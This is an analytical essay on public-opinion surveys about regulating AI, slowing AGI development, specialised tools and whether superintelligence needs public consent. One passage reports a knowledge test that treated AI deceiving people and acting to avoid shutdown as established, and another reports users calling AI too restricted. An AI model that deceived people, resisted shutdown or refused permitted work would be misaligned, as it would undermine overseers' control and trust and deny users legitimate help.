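*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person made nine choices between two proposals for regulating AI, with three choices each about the workplace, policing and warfare. This design separates people's views on the different parts of a proposal. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the possible benefits and risks of AI in that setting.

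Each proposal had three features: its purpose (to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would write it (governments or technology firms), and where it would apply (nationally or internationally). Because each feature varied randomly and independently, the researchers could compare all the proposals aimed at safety with all those aimed at innovation, whoever wrote them and wherever they applied.

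People chose proposals aimed at safety more often, by 12 percentage points. This means that they picked about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones. But in about 43% of choices both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the result. If *p* is the chance that someone picks the safety proposal when the purposes differ, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%,

which puts *p* at about 60%. People therefore favoured safety by roughly three to two, whereas Statement A won by eight to one. The two results are not strictly comparable, since one comes from seven countries and both of its options involve regulation. But they suggest that the preference for caution is real and that a package can make it look much stronger than it is.

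The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and small enough in China to be due to chance. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Overall, respondents slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but Brazilian respondents leaned towards firms and Chinese respondents towards national rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matters for proposals that depend on a treaty.

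### Polls by organisations without a campaign

News organisations and universities have asked simpler questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC draws its respondents from a randomly recruited panel, which is usually more reliable than a panel of volunteers.

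Other pollsters have asked almost the same question. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers a poll of registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
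|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, development of AI | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| YouGov, advance of AI | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Fox News, use of AI | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |

The results agree closely, given the different wording and samples. An earlier Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, so even the same pollster's figures can differ by several points within weeks.

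Differences between groups are less consistent. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans held that view. Republicans may have followed President Trump, who opposes a slowdown because of competition with China, but differences between the two pollsters' methods may also explain part of the change. Differences by age are even less clear. Fox News found more concern about speed among voters over 65 than among those under 30, and AP-NORC found the reverse.

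People who think AI is developing too fast may have different systems in mind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A self-driving truck is a specialised tool, so stopping short of AGI would not address his worry.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said this of growing the economy, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These priorities can conflict, but people rated each one separately and did not have to choose between them.

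The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or were undecided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about another September poll, likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

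Longer-running surveys show that attitudes to AI have gradually become more negative. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the proportion who feel angry about AI has risen faster, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

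### How the wording changes the result

Wording has its clearest effect on questions about a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. In Quinnipiac's later poll, only 30% chose to stop. Support for a pause probably hadn't collapsed between the two surveys, because opinion of AI had become more negative.

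A better explanation is that Quinnipiac made people choose one policy from a list that included slowing down, while the institute let respondents support several. In the institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported a pause, so at least 37% must have supported both (73 + 64 − 100). Someone who mainly wants AI to slow down might accept a pause when asked about it alone, but choose the milder option when it is available.

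The terms of a trade-off matter too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The table compares this question with three others about caution.

| Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | 9% |
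| Statement A or Statement B (Future of Life Institute) | 80% | 10% |
| Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara) | About 80% | About 20% |
| Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers University) | 59% | 25% |

The cautious option gets a majority each time, but its support ranges from 59% to 86%. The options in the Rutgers question are two extremes, so people who want moderate regulation have no obvious answer. Even moderates can accept the cautious option in Quinnipiac's question, and many people may not see slower development as much of a drawback. Mentioning China did not produce a majority for speed, which weakens the idea that Americans favour caution only because pollsters leave out international competition.

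Surveys differ even more on general questions about harm and benefit. Pew Research Center found that only 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, while Quinnipiac found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Pew offered a middle answer, which many people with mixed feelings chose. The Wisconsin survey asked about science, where the benefits are easier to imagine.

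Questions about jobs show a smaller effect. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs available". In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about "job opportunities for people" and offered a milder option, that AI would not make much of a difference.

| Expected effect on jobs | CBS News, May 2026 | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Quinnipiac, April 2025 |
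|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 65% | 70% | 56% |
| Increase | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Little or no effect | 17% | 18% | 24% |

CBS found more than twice as many optimists as Quinnipiac, possibly because its question mentioned an increase in jobs first. But the proportion expecting fewer jobs differed by only five points between the two pollsters, whereas it rose by 14 points when Quinnipiac repeated its question a year later. Repeating the same question therefore gives the best evidence of a change in opinion, even if the wording is imperfect. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports answers to one such question, which Research!America has asked since 2020. More people now choose the one of its two statements that combines job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data, so the results cannot show which of these worries people most.

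### Agreement, knowledge and sponsorship

In February, 69% of likely voters agreed with the declaration's demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence, and 9% disagreed. Results like this could overstate support, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

The February poll gives a rough idea of the size of the bias, because it asked about some subjects both as a choice between opposing statements and as a statement to agree or disagree with.

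| Subject | Chose the cautious statement | Agreed with a similar statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI should not replace close relationships | 73% | 72% |
| AI companies should be responsible for harm | 72% | 73% |
| People should keep control of AI | 77% | 85% |

The two forms gave nearly the same result on relationships and responsibility, but differed by eight points on control. Agreement bias therefore seems to be a smaller problem here than the choice of alternatives. The pollster also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, some of which asked about fictional politicians and policies. This probably reduced the influence of respondents who agree with anything.

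People who agree with one statement in a survey may also agree with its opposite. In the Wisconsin survey, 70% agreed that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, which is reasonable because AI could have both kinds of outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development. At least a few must have supported both, which is less reasonable.

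Another problem is that people who have never heard of AGI have to form an opinion from a short description. The 2025 survey tested respondents' knowledge by asking what AI can already do. Among the 24% who scored high, 71% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those who scored low. This suggests that people become more cautious as they learn more.

But the test partly measured awareness of AI's dangers. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone who had followed news about AI risks would score well. Self-assessed knowledge showed the opposite pattern, with 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supporting unrestricted development. Some of them may overrate their knowledge, while others may know the technology well and also make a living from it. Lundgren and Tallberg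 asked three more neutral questions, such as which technology identifies faces, and found that people who answered all three correctly supported regulation more strongly. This is better evidence that ignorance does not explain public support for regulation, although supporting regulation is much less specific than opposing AGI.

Pollsters can also brief respondents before asking for their views. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) explains how AI programs learn from examples and have become somewhat autonomous before presenting policy options. Briefing respondents makes their answers better informed, but it gives whoever writes the briefing more influence over those answers.

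Sponsorship may also have influenced the results, because the Future of Life Institute wants limits on advanced AI and chose the questions, the descriptions and the headlines. Its results on general caution resemble those of organisations that do not campaign on the issue, so sponsorship probably did not create the overall pattern. The effect of sponsorship is harder to judge on expert-level and superhuman AI, because no independent survey closely matches the institute's. In 2025 the institute believed its survey was the first large public one on the subject, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more.

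### What people expect from AI

People's preferences also depend on what they think AI will do. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), at Umeå University, sent a survey to a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. *When Will AI Transform Society?* reports what proportion thought each AI development in the survey would ever happen.

| Development | Expect it |
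|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% |
| A severe decline in democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 28.4% |

More than half of the respondents must have expected medical breakthroughs without expecting machines to match people at every job. They evidently believe that medical progress does not depend on AGI. Whether or not they are right, they have little reason to accept the risks of AGI for the sake of better medicine.

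Expectations were very different in the American survey a year later, when 75% of respondents thought that companies would develop expert-level AI and 49% thought this would happen within two years. AI had improved in the meantime, but the surveys also used different standards. The Swedish survey asked about machines doing "all types of jobs", which includes plumbing and childcare, while the American survey described expert performance across a wide range of tasks and told respondents that companies were already working on it.

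Experts' answers depend on wording too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

### Whether people would choose specialised tools

The polls cover two of Aguirre's three properties fairly well. Most Americans want conditions on AI that matches experts, stricter conditions on AI that surpasses everyone, and human control over what AI systems do. The polls provide almost no evidence on generality. The pollsters did not ask whether people would rather have one system that handles medicine, law and accounting or three systems that each handle one.

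The most relevant clues suggest that people care more about what is at stake than about how general a system is. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports on 2,500 adults surveyed in March. They were comfortable with AI proofreading text or searching online, which general chatbots do, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Specialised tools could do all four of those jobs, and a driverless taxi is already a specialised tool.

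Specialised tools would also leave a common fear unaddressed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People could cause such harm with a narrow program, such as one that designs toxic molecules. People who are anxious about AI therefore do not necessarily support replacing AGI with specialised tools.

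A pollster who asked people directly whether they prefer AGI or specialised tools would have to tell them what each could deliver, which researchers dispute. Suppose the pollster told half the respondents that specialised tools could cure most major diseases, and the other half that only AGI could. If 75% of the first group but only 40% of the second chose tools, most of the apparent preference would depend on a factual claim that no respondent could check. A survey using Lundgren and Tallberg's method could vary generality, autonomy, expected cures and effects on jobs separately, to show which ones people would give up for the others.

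Surveys so far show majority support in the US for slower development, independent safety standards and human control. A permanent ban on AGI appears to lack majority support, since only 17% chose one for expert-level AI. A temporary halt until AGI is proven safe has more support, though how much depends on whether respondents can choose a slowdown instead.

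## What behaviour shows about preferences and how much they should count

Surveys record stated preferences, or what people say they want. Economists often put more trust in revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose or buy. By that measure, general-purpose AI is very popular. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports a newer company figure of over 1.2 billion in December 2026, up from 900 million in February.

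Supporters of general systems can argue that people have already chosen them. People use ChatGPT for contracts, recipes and computer programs, although they could look for a separate tool for each. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said in an interview for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* that AI had brought professional-level skill in cybersecurity, design, marketing and project management all at once. Someone who cannot afford four specialists has good reason to prefer one general assistant to four tools.

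### What using a chatbot reveals

Just over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users pay for it, or about one in twelve. The others' use shows only that they find it worth their time and, for many, worth seeing advertisements. If a specialised legal tool costs $30 a month and a general chatbot is free, someone may choose the chatbot more for its price than for its generality.

Using a chatbot, which mostly waits for instructions, is also different from choosing AGI. Customers choose among the products on sale, but they can't use that choice to reject what the company builds next. Even free users help pay for those later products through advertising, which reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion on ChatGPT less than 200 days after it began.

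The views of heavy users are a more direct test. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, about 6% of whom used AI every day both at work and at home. These daily users were much less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, slightly more than the 71% of the whole sample who did.

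People's behaviour can still show that what they say or assume about themselves is wrong. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which consumers preferred games designed by AI to games designed by people, even when the researchers made it very clear that no human had helped design the AI games. Some of these consumers had just designed games for the same market, so they had a reason to favour human work. The result weakens Imas's suggestion that customers may insist on human service, although playing a game is very different from having a doctor explain a diagnosis. It also doesn't show that the consumers wanted human designers to lose their jobs, because they were choosing a game and their choice had almost no effect on the industry.

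### Users who would pay to remove a product

People can also use something while wishing that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with TikTok and Instagram among US college students. They measured three things:

- how much money a student would accept to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed;
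- how much she would accept if the other participating students at her university were leaving too;
- whether she would pay, or want payment, for all of them to leave together, herself included.

The students' answers could have real consequences because the researchers planned to carry out the mass departure at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students. The payment procedure gave students no reason to exaggerate.

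| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if the others left too | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Users who were worse off because the platform existed | 64% | 48% |

Students wanted the money in the first row partly because leaving on their own would cut them off from their friends, so a company can't conclude from that row alone that its product makes them much better off. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

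The economists call this a product market trap. Let *u*(1,1) be the value of using the product when others use it, and *u*(0,1) the value of not using it when others do. If the value of a world without the product is zero, a user is trapped when

*u*(1,1) > *u*(0,1) and *u*(1,1) < 0.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly lower final figures for TikTok. Users valued their own access at $55 and would pay $24 for everyone to leave. The average user therefore loses $24 by staying, *u*(1,1), but would lose $79 by leaving alone, *u*(0,1).

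In the same experiment, students who used map apps wanted to keep them, for themselves and for everyone else, so a general dislike of technology companies does not explain the result. It is less certain how far the result applies beyond these students. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from only 25 people.

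In a separate survey by the same economists, 91% of iPhone owners would have preferred Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The question was hypothetical, but the answers show that people can buy each new version and yet want fewer of them. Someone could likewise use every new AI model and still tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.

### Whether AI could be a similar trap

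AI would be a trap of this kind only if its spread made life worse for people who avoid it and users lost more from other people's use than they gained from their own. Neither condition is likely to hold when someone asks a chatbot to explain a medical letter, because other people lose nothing.

Competition can lead people to buy a tool that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two freelance programmers split $1,000 of work a week equally, and an AI assistant costs $20. If only one buys it, she wins 70% of the work and keeps $680, while the other gets $300. If both buy it, they still split the work equally and keep $480 each. Each is better off buying the assistant whatever the other does, but both had more money before it existed. A freelance programmer in France described something similar to Anthropic's interviewer: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." Half of the people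 interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, and just under a fifth mentioned productivity gains that turned out to be illusory.

The programmers' customers may gain, however, if they get better software sooner, whereas trapped social media users have no customers who could benefit. A competitive trap for workers can therefore still benefit society as a whole, so it is harder to conclude from workers' wishes alone that AI should not exist.

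The closest experiment on AI concerns schools. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child. They would pay about $11 (over 60%) more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if only 20% did.

Some parents also read about a field experiment in which school students with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but would still pay almost as much for the subscription. However, the information did make them more likely to want AI kept from all students. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred that no student be allowed to use it, compared with 44% of those who had read only about AI's benefits.

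This looks like a trap, but the evidence is weaker than for TikTok. Real money was at stake when parents made choices about their own child's subscription, whereas they only had to say yes or no to a ban. Some of those who wanted a ban may not have wanted the subscription. About half of the people recruited failed a question about how the payment worked and took no further part. However, many parents who supported a ban but let their children use AI explained that they did not want their children to fall behind.

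The parents could not choose a specialised alternative. Bursztyn and colleagues cite evidence that an AI tutor that guides students through problems instead of solving them helps while students use it and does little or no harm to later learning. A parent worried by unrestricted AI might have welcomed that tutor. But a specialised program that writes essays could create the same pressure as a general chatbot, so the problem comes more from competition between students than from the AI's generality.

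### Which tasks workers would hand over

Workers often want AI for some parts of their job and not others. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers considered computer-based tasks from their own jobs, such as assessing a borrower's credit, and thought about how much they enjoyed each one and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

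Workers gave 46% of the 844 tasks an average rating above 3. This figure understates their interest in automation, because a 3 meant that they wanted it "moderately". Only 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, however, only 17% of tasks scored above 3. Some people in these jobs wanted help with organising their work but not with creating it.

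Shao and colleagues also used a scale of human involvement from 1, where AI does the task alone, to 5, where it needs a person throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The researchers interpret these ratings as how much control workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would happily hand over a task but does not trust AI to do it well would also have given a high rating.

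Opinions about which tasks need human involvement can quickly become outdated. In early 2025, the experts chose the highest level of human involvement for most tasks in only two occupations, aerospace engineering and mathematics. By late 2026, general models had proved major theorems largely by themselves.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on usage figures. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude usage around the end of 2024. Some of these occupations may employ few people, but early chatbot use came disproportionately from people who like new technology or work with software. Start-ups backed by Y Combinator were also about as likely to target tasks that workers wanted to keep as tasks they wanted to hand over.

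Anthropic's 2026 survey found more reluctance than Shao and colleagues did. For most of the 14 kinds of work it covered, a majority of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own job. Nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, where they thought AI was most capable. Shao and colleagues recruited workers through two online work platforms and LinkedIn, and these workers may be more comfortable with AI than the general public. Anthropic's sample also included people whose jobs involve little research or data analysis, who may have seen no use for AI in those tasks.

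In both studies, people's answers differed by task. Neither included a question about whether people would rather have one assistant for all the tasks they wanted to hand over or a separate tool for each. In Anthropic's survey, people were more willing to accept AI for the kinds of work they thought it did well, so acceptance may grow as models improve.

### What people ask for in their own words

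Open questions let people raise matters a pollster did not think of. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other quality reached 25%.

Even people who asked for the truth meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted experts' views, and others wanted unpopular opinions that they thought AI was suppressing. They also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. Of those who mentioned this, 57% wanted AI to seem human and 33% did not.

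Only six people wanted AI to be more capable, ambitious or intelligent, but people asked about behaviour are more likely to request politeness or honesty than new abilities. Only four wanted AI to choose its own goals, and eight objected to that. More people, 18%, opposed AI influencing its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions.

The answers averaged about 40 words and came from English-speaking crowdworkers, so they show what came to mind first for people used to online surveys. Classifying them also required judgement, and two researchers who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

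Anthropic's interview study was much larger, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude interviewed them in December 2025, asking what they would want AI to do for them if they had a magic wand, and then sorted the answers. The most common main wish was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth (14%) and help with organising life (14%). Many who began by talking about productivity turned out to want more time with their families.

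Only 9% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to solve large problems for society, such as disease. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. The two results are compatible because the interviewer asked what AI could do "for you", while the survey let people choose three hopes from a list of 17. They show that everyday usefulness and medical progress are separate reasons for wanting AI. A good general assistant could satisfy most of the wishes in the interviews without being AGI.

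Everyone interviewed already used Claude and volunteered to talk to it. The interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, which may also have made the answers more positive. Even in this group, 22% worried about jobs and the economy, and another 22% about losing human autonomy. Only 7% raised the danger of uncontrollable AI or extinction, while 12% complained that AI was too restricted.

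### Whether superintelligence should require public support

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement about safety. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Bengio as wanting the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". Acemoglu is among the Nobel laureates who signed the statement.

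Superintelligence could harm people even if they refuse to buy or use AI. Given the trap experiments, even a user's purchase is poor evidence of consent. A parent who pays for a subscription because other parents have done so has not approved of what AI is doing to schools, but she could express her view of it in a vote. Voters can replace a government they regret electing, but they might not be able to undo the release of a superintelligence.

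The statement does not specify how much support is enough or who should measure it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll behind this figure, 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% could include people who want fast development with safety rules and people with no opinion. An AI company could make the opposite mistake by treating 1.2 billion users as proof of public support. A workable rule would have to set the question, who votes and the required majority in advance.

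#### Uninformed and changeable opinions

Critics can object that most people know too little about superintelligence to decide. Opinions also change easily. In the experiment with parents, a short passage about one study raised support for keeping AI out of schools by 13 percentage points.

The statement partly answers this by leaving scientists to judge whether the technology would be safe and voters to decide whether they want it. People do not need to understand neural networks to say whether they would accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing, but they would need an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about it.

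A citizens' assembly could help voters form a considered view. Randomly chosen people would hear from experts and advocates on different sides, discuss the question and make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly with 99 members to consider abortion in 2016 and 2017. The members recommended legalisation, and about two thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. An assembly on superintelligence would face a harder task, because its members would have to judge predictions about a technology that nobody has built. Whoever chose the experts would also have considerable influence.

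The Irish government still held a referendum, since 99 people could advise the public but not consent on its behalf. For a decision that might be irreversible, a government could hold two votes a year apart. This would reduce the chance that a temporary shift in opinion determined the result, but it would delay any benefits by at least a year.

#### One country's voters

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and several of the leading AI companies. If American voters blocked superintelligence, they could delay its benefits for people elsewhere, some of whom may see AI differently. In Anthropic's interviews, users in Africa, South America and much of Asia were more optimistic than those in Europe and the United States. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of users had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. People in poorer countries often hoped AI would make up for a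 shortage of teachers or help them start a business without investors.

These hopes are mostly about general assistants, which the statement would still allow. Building superintelligence without a vote would also impose one country's decision on the rest of the world, and far fewer people would have made that decision. This is a good reply to the claim that a national vote is less fair than leaving the decision to companies, but it does not make a national vote fair.

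An international vote would raise a further difficulty, because neither an overall majority nor a majority in each country is obviously the right rule when everyone shares the risk. Suppose three countries have 100 million, 300 million and 1.4 billion voters. Requiring only an overall majority would let the largest country decide alone, while requiring a majority in each country would let just over 50 million people in the smallest block the other two.

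#### Patients who are outvoted

A vote counts people equally even when some have much more at stake. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 have a fatal disease, and superintelligence would give each of them 30 more years of life. The risk of catastrophe would reduce the life expectancy of each of the other 90 by two years. The 90 would vote against it, although the patients would gain 300 years in total and their neighbours would lose 180. If the neighbours lost four years each, they would lose 360 in total, and the majority's choice would also be the one that preserved more years of life. Bostrom's calculation concerns the same trade-off, and it favours an earlier launch for people with little time left.

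One reply is that healthy people care more about patients than the example assumes. Many have sick relatives or expect to become ill themselves, and curing diseases was Americans' most common hope for AI. Voters could also ban superintelligence while funding specialised medical AI and giving dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs.

Häggström's point about consent also supports the neighbours, who would otherwise face a risk they had voted against. The vote would harm the patients much less if specialised tools could find a cure only a year later than superintelligence would, because most of the 10 might live to receive it. If only superintelligence could find a cure, the patients would die as a result of the vote.
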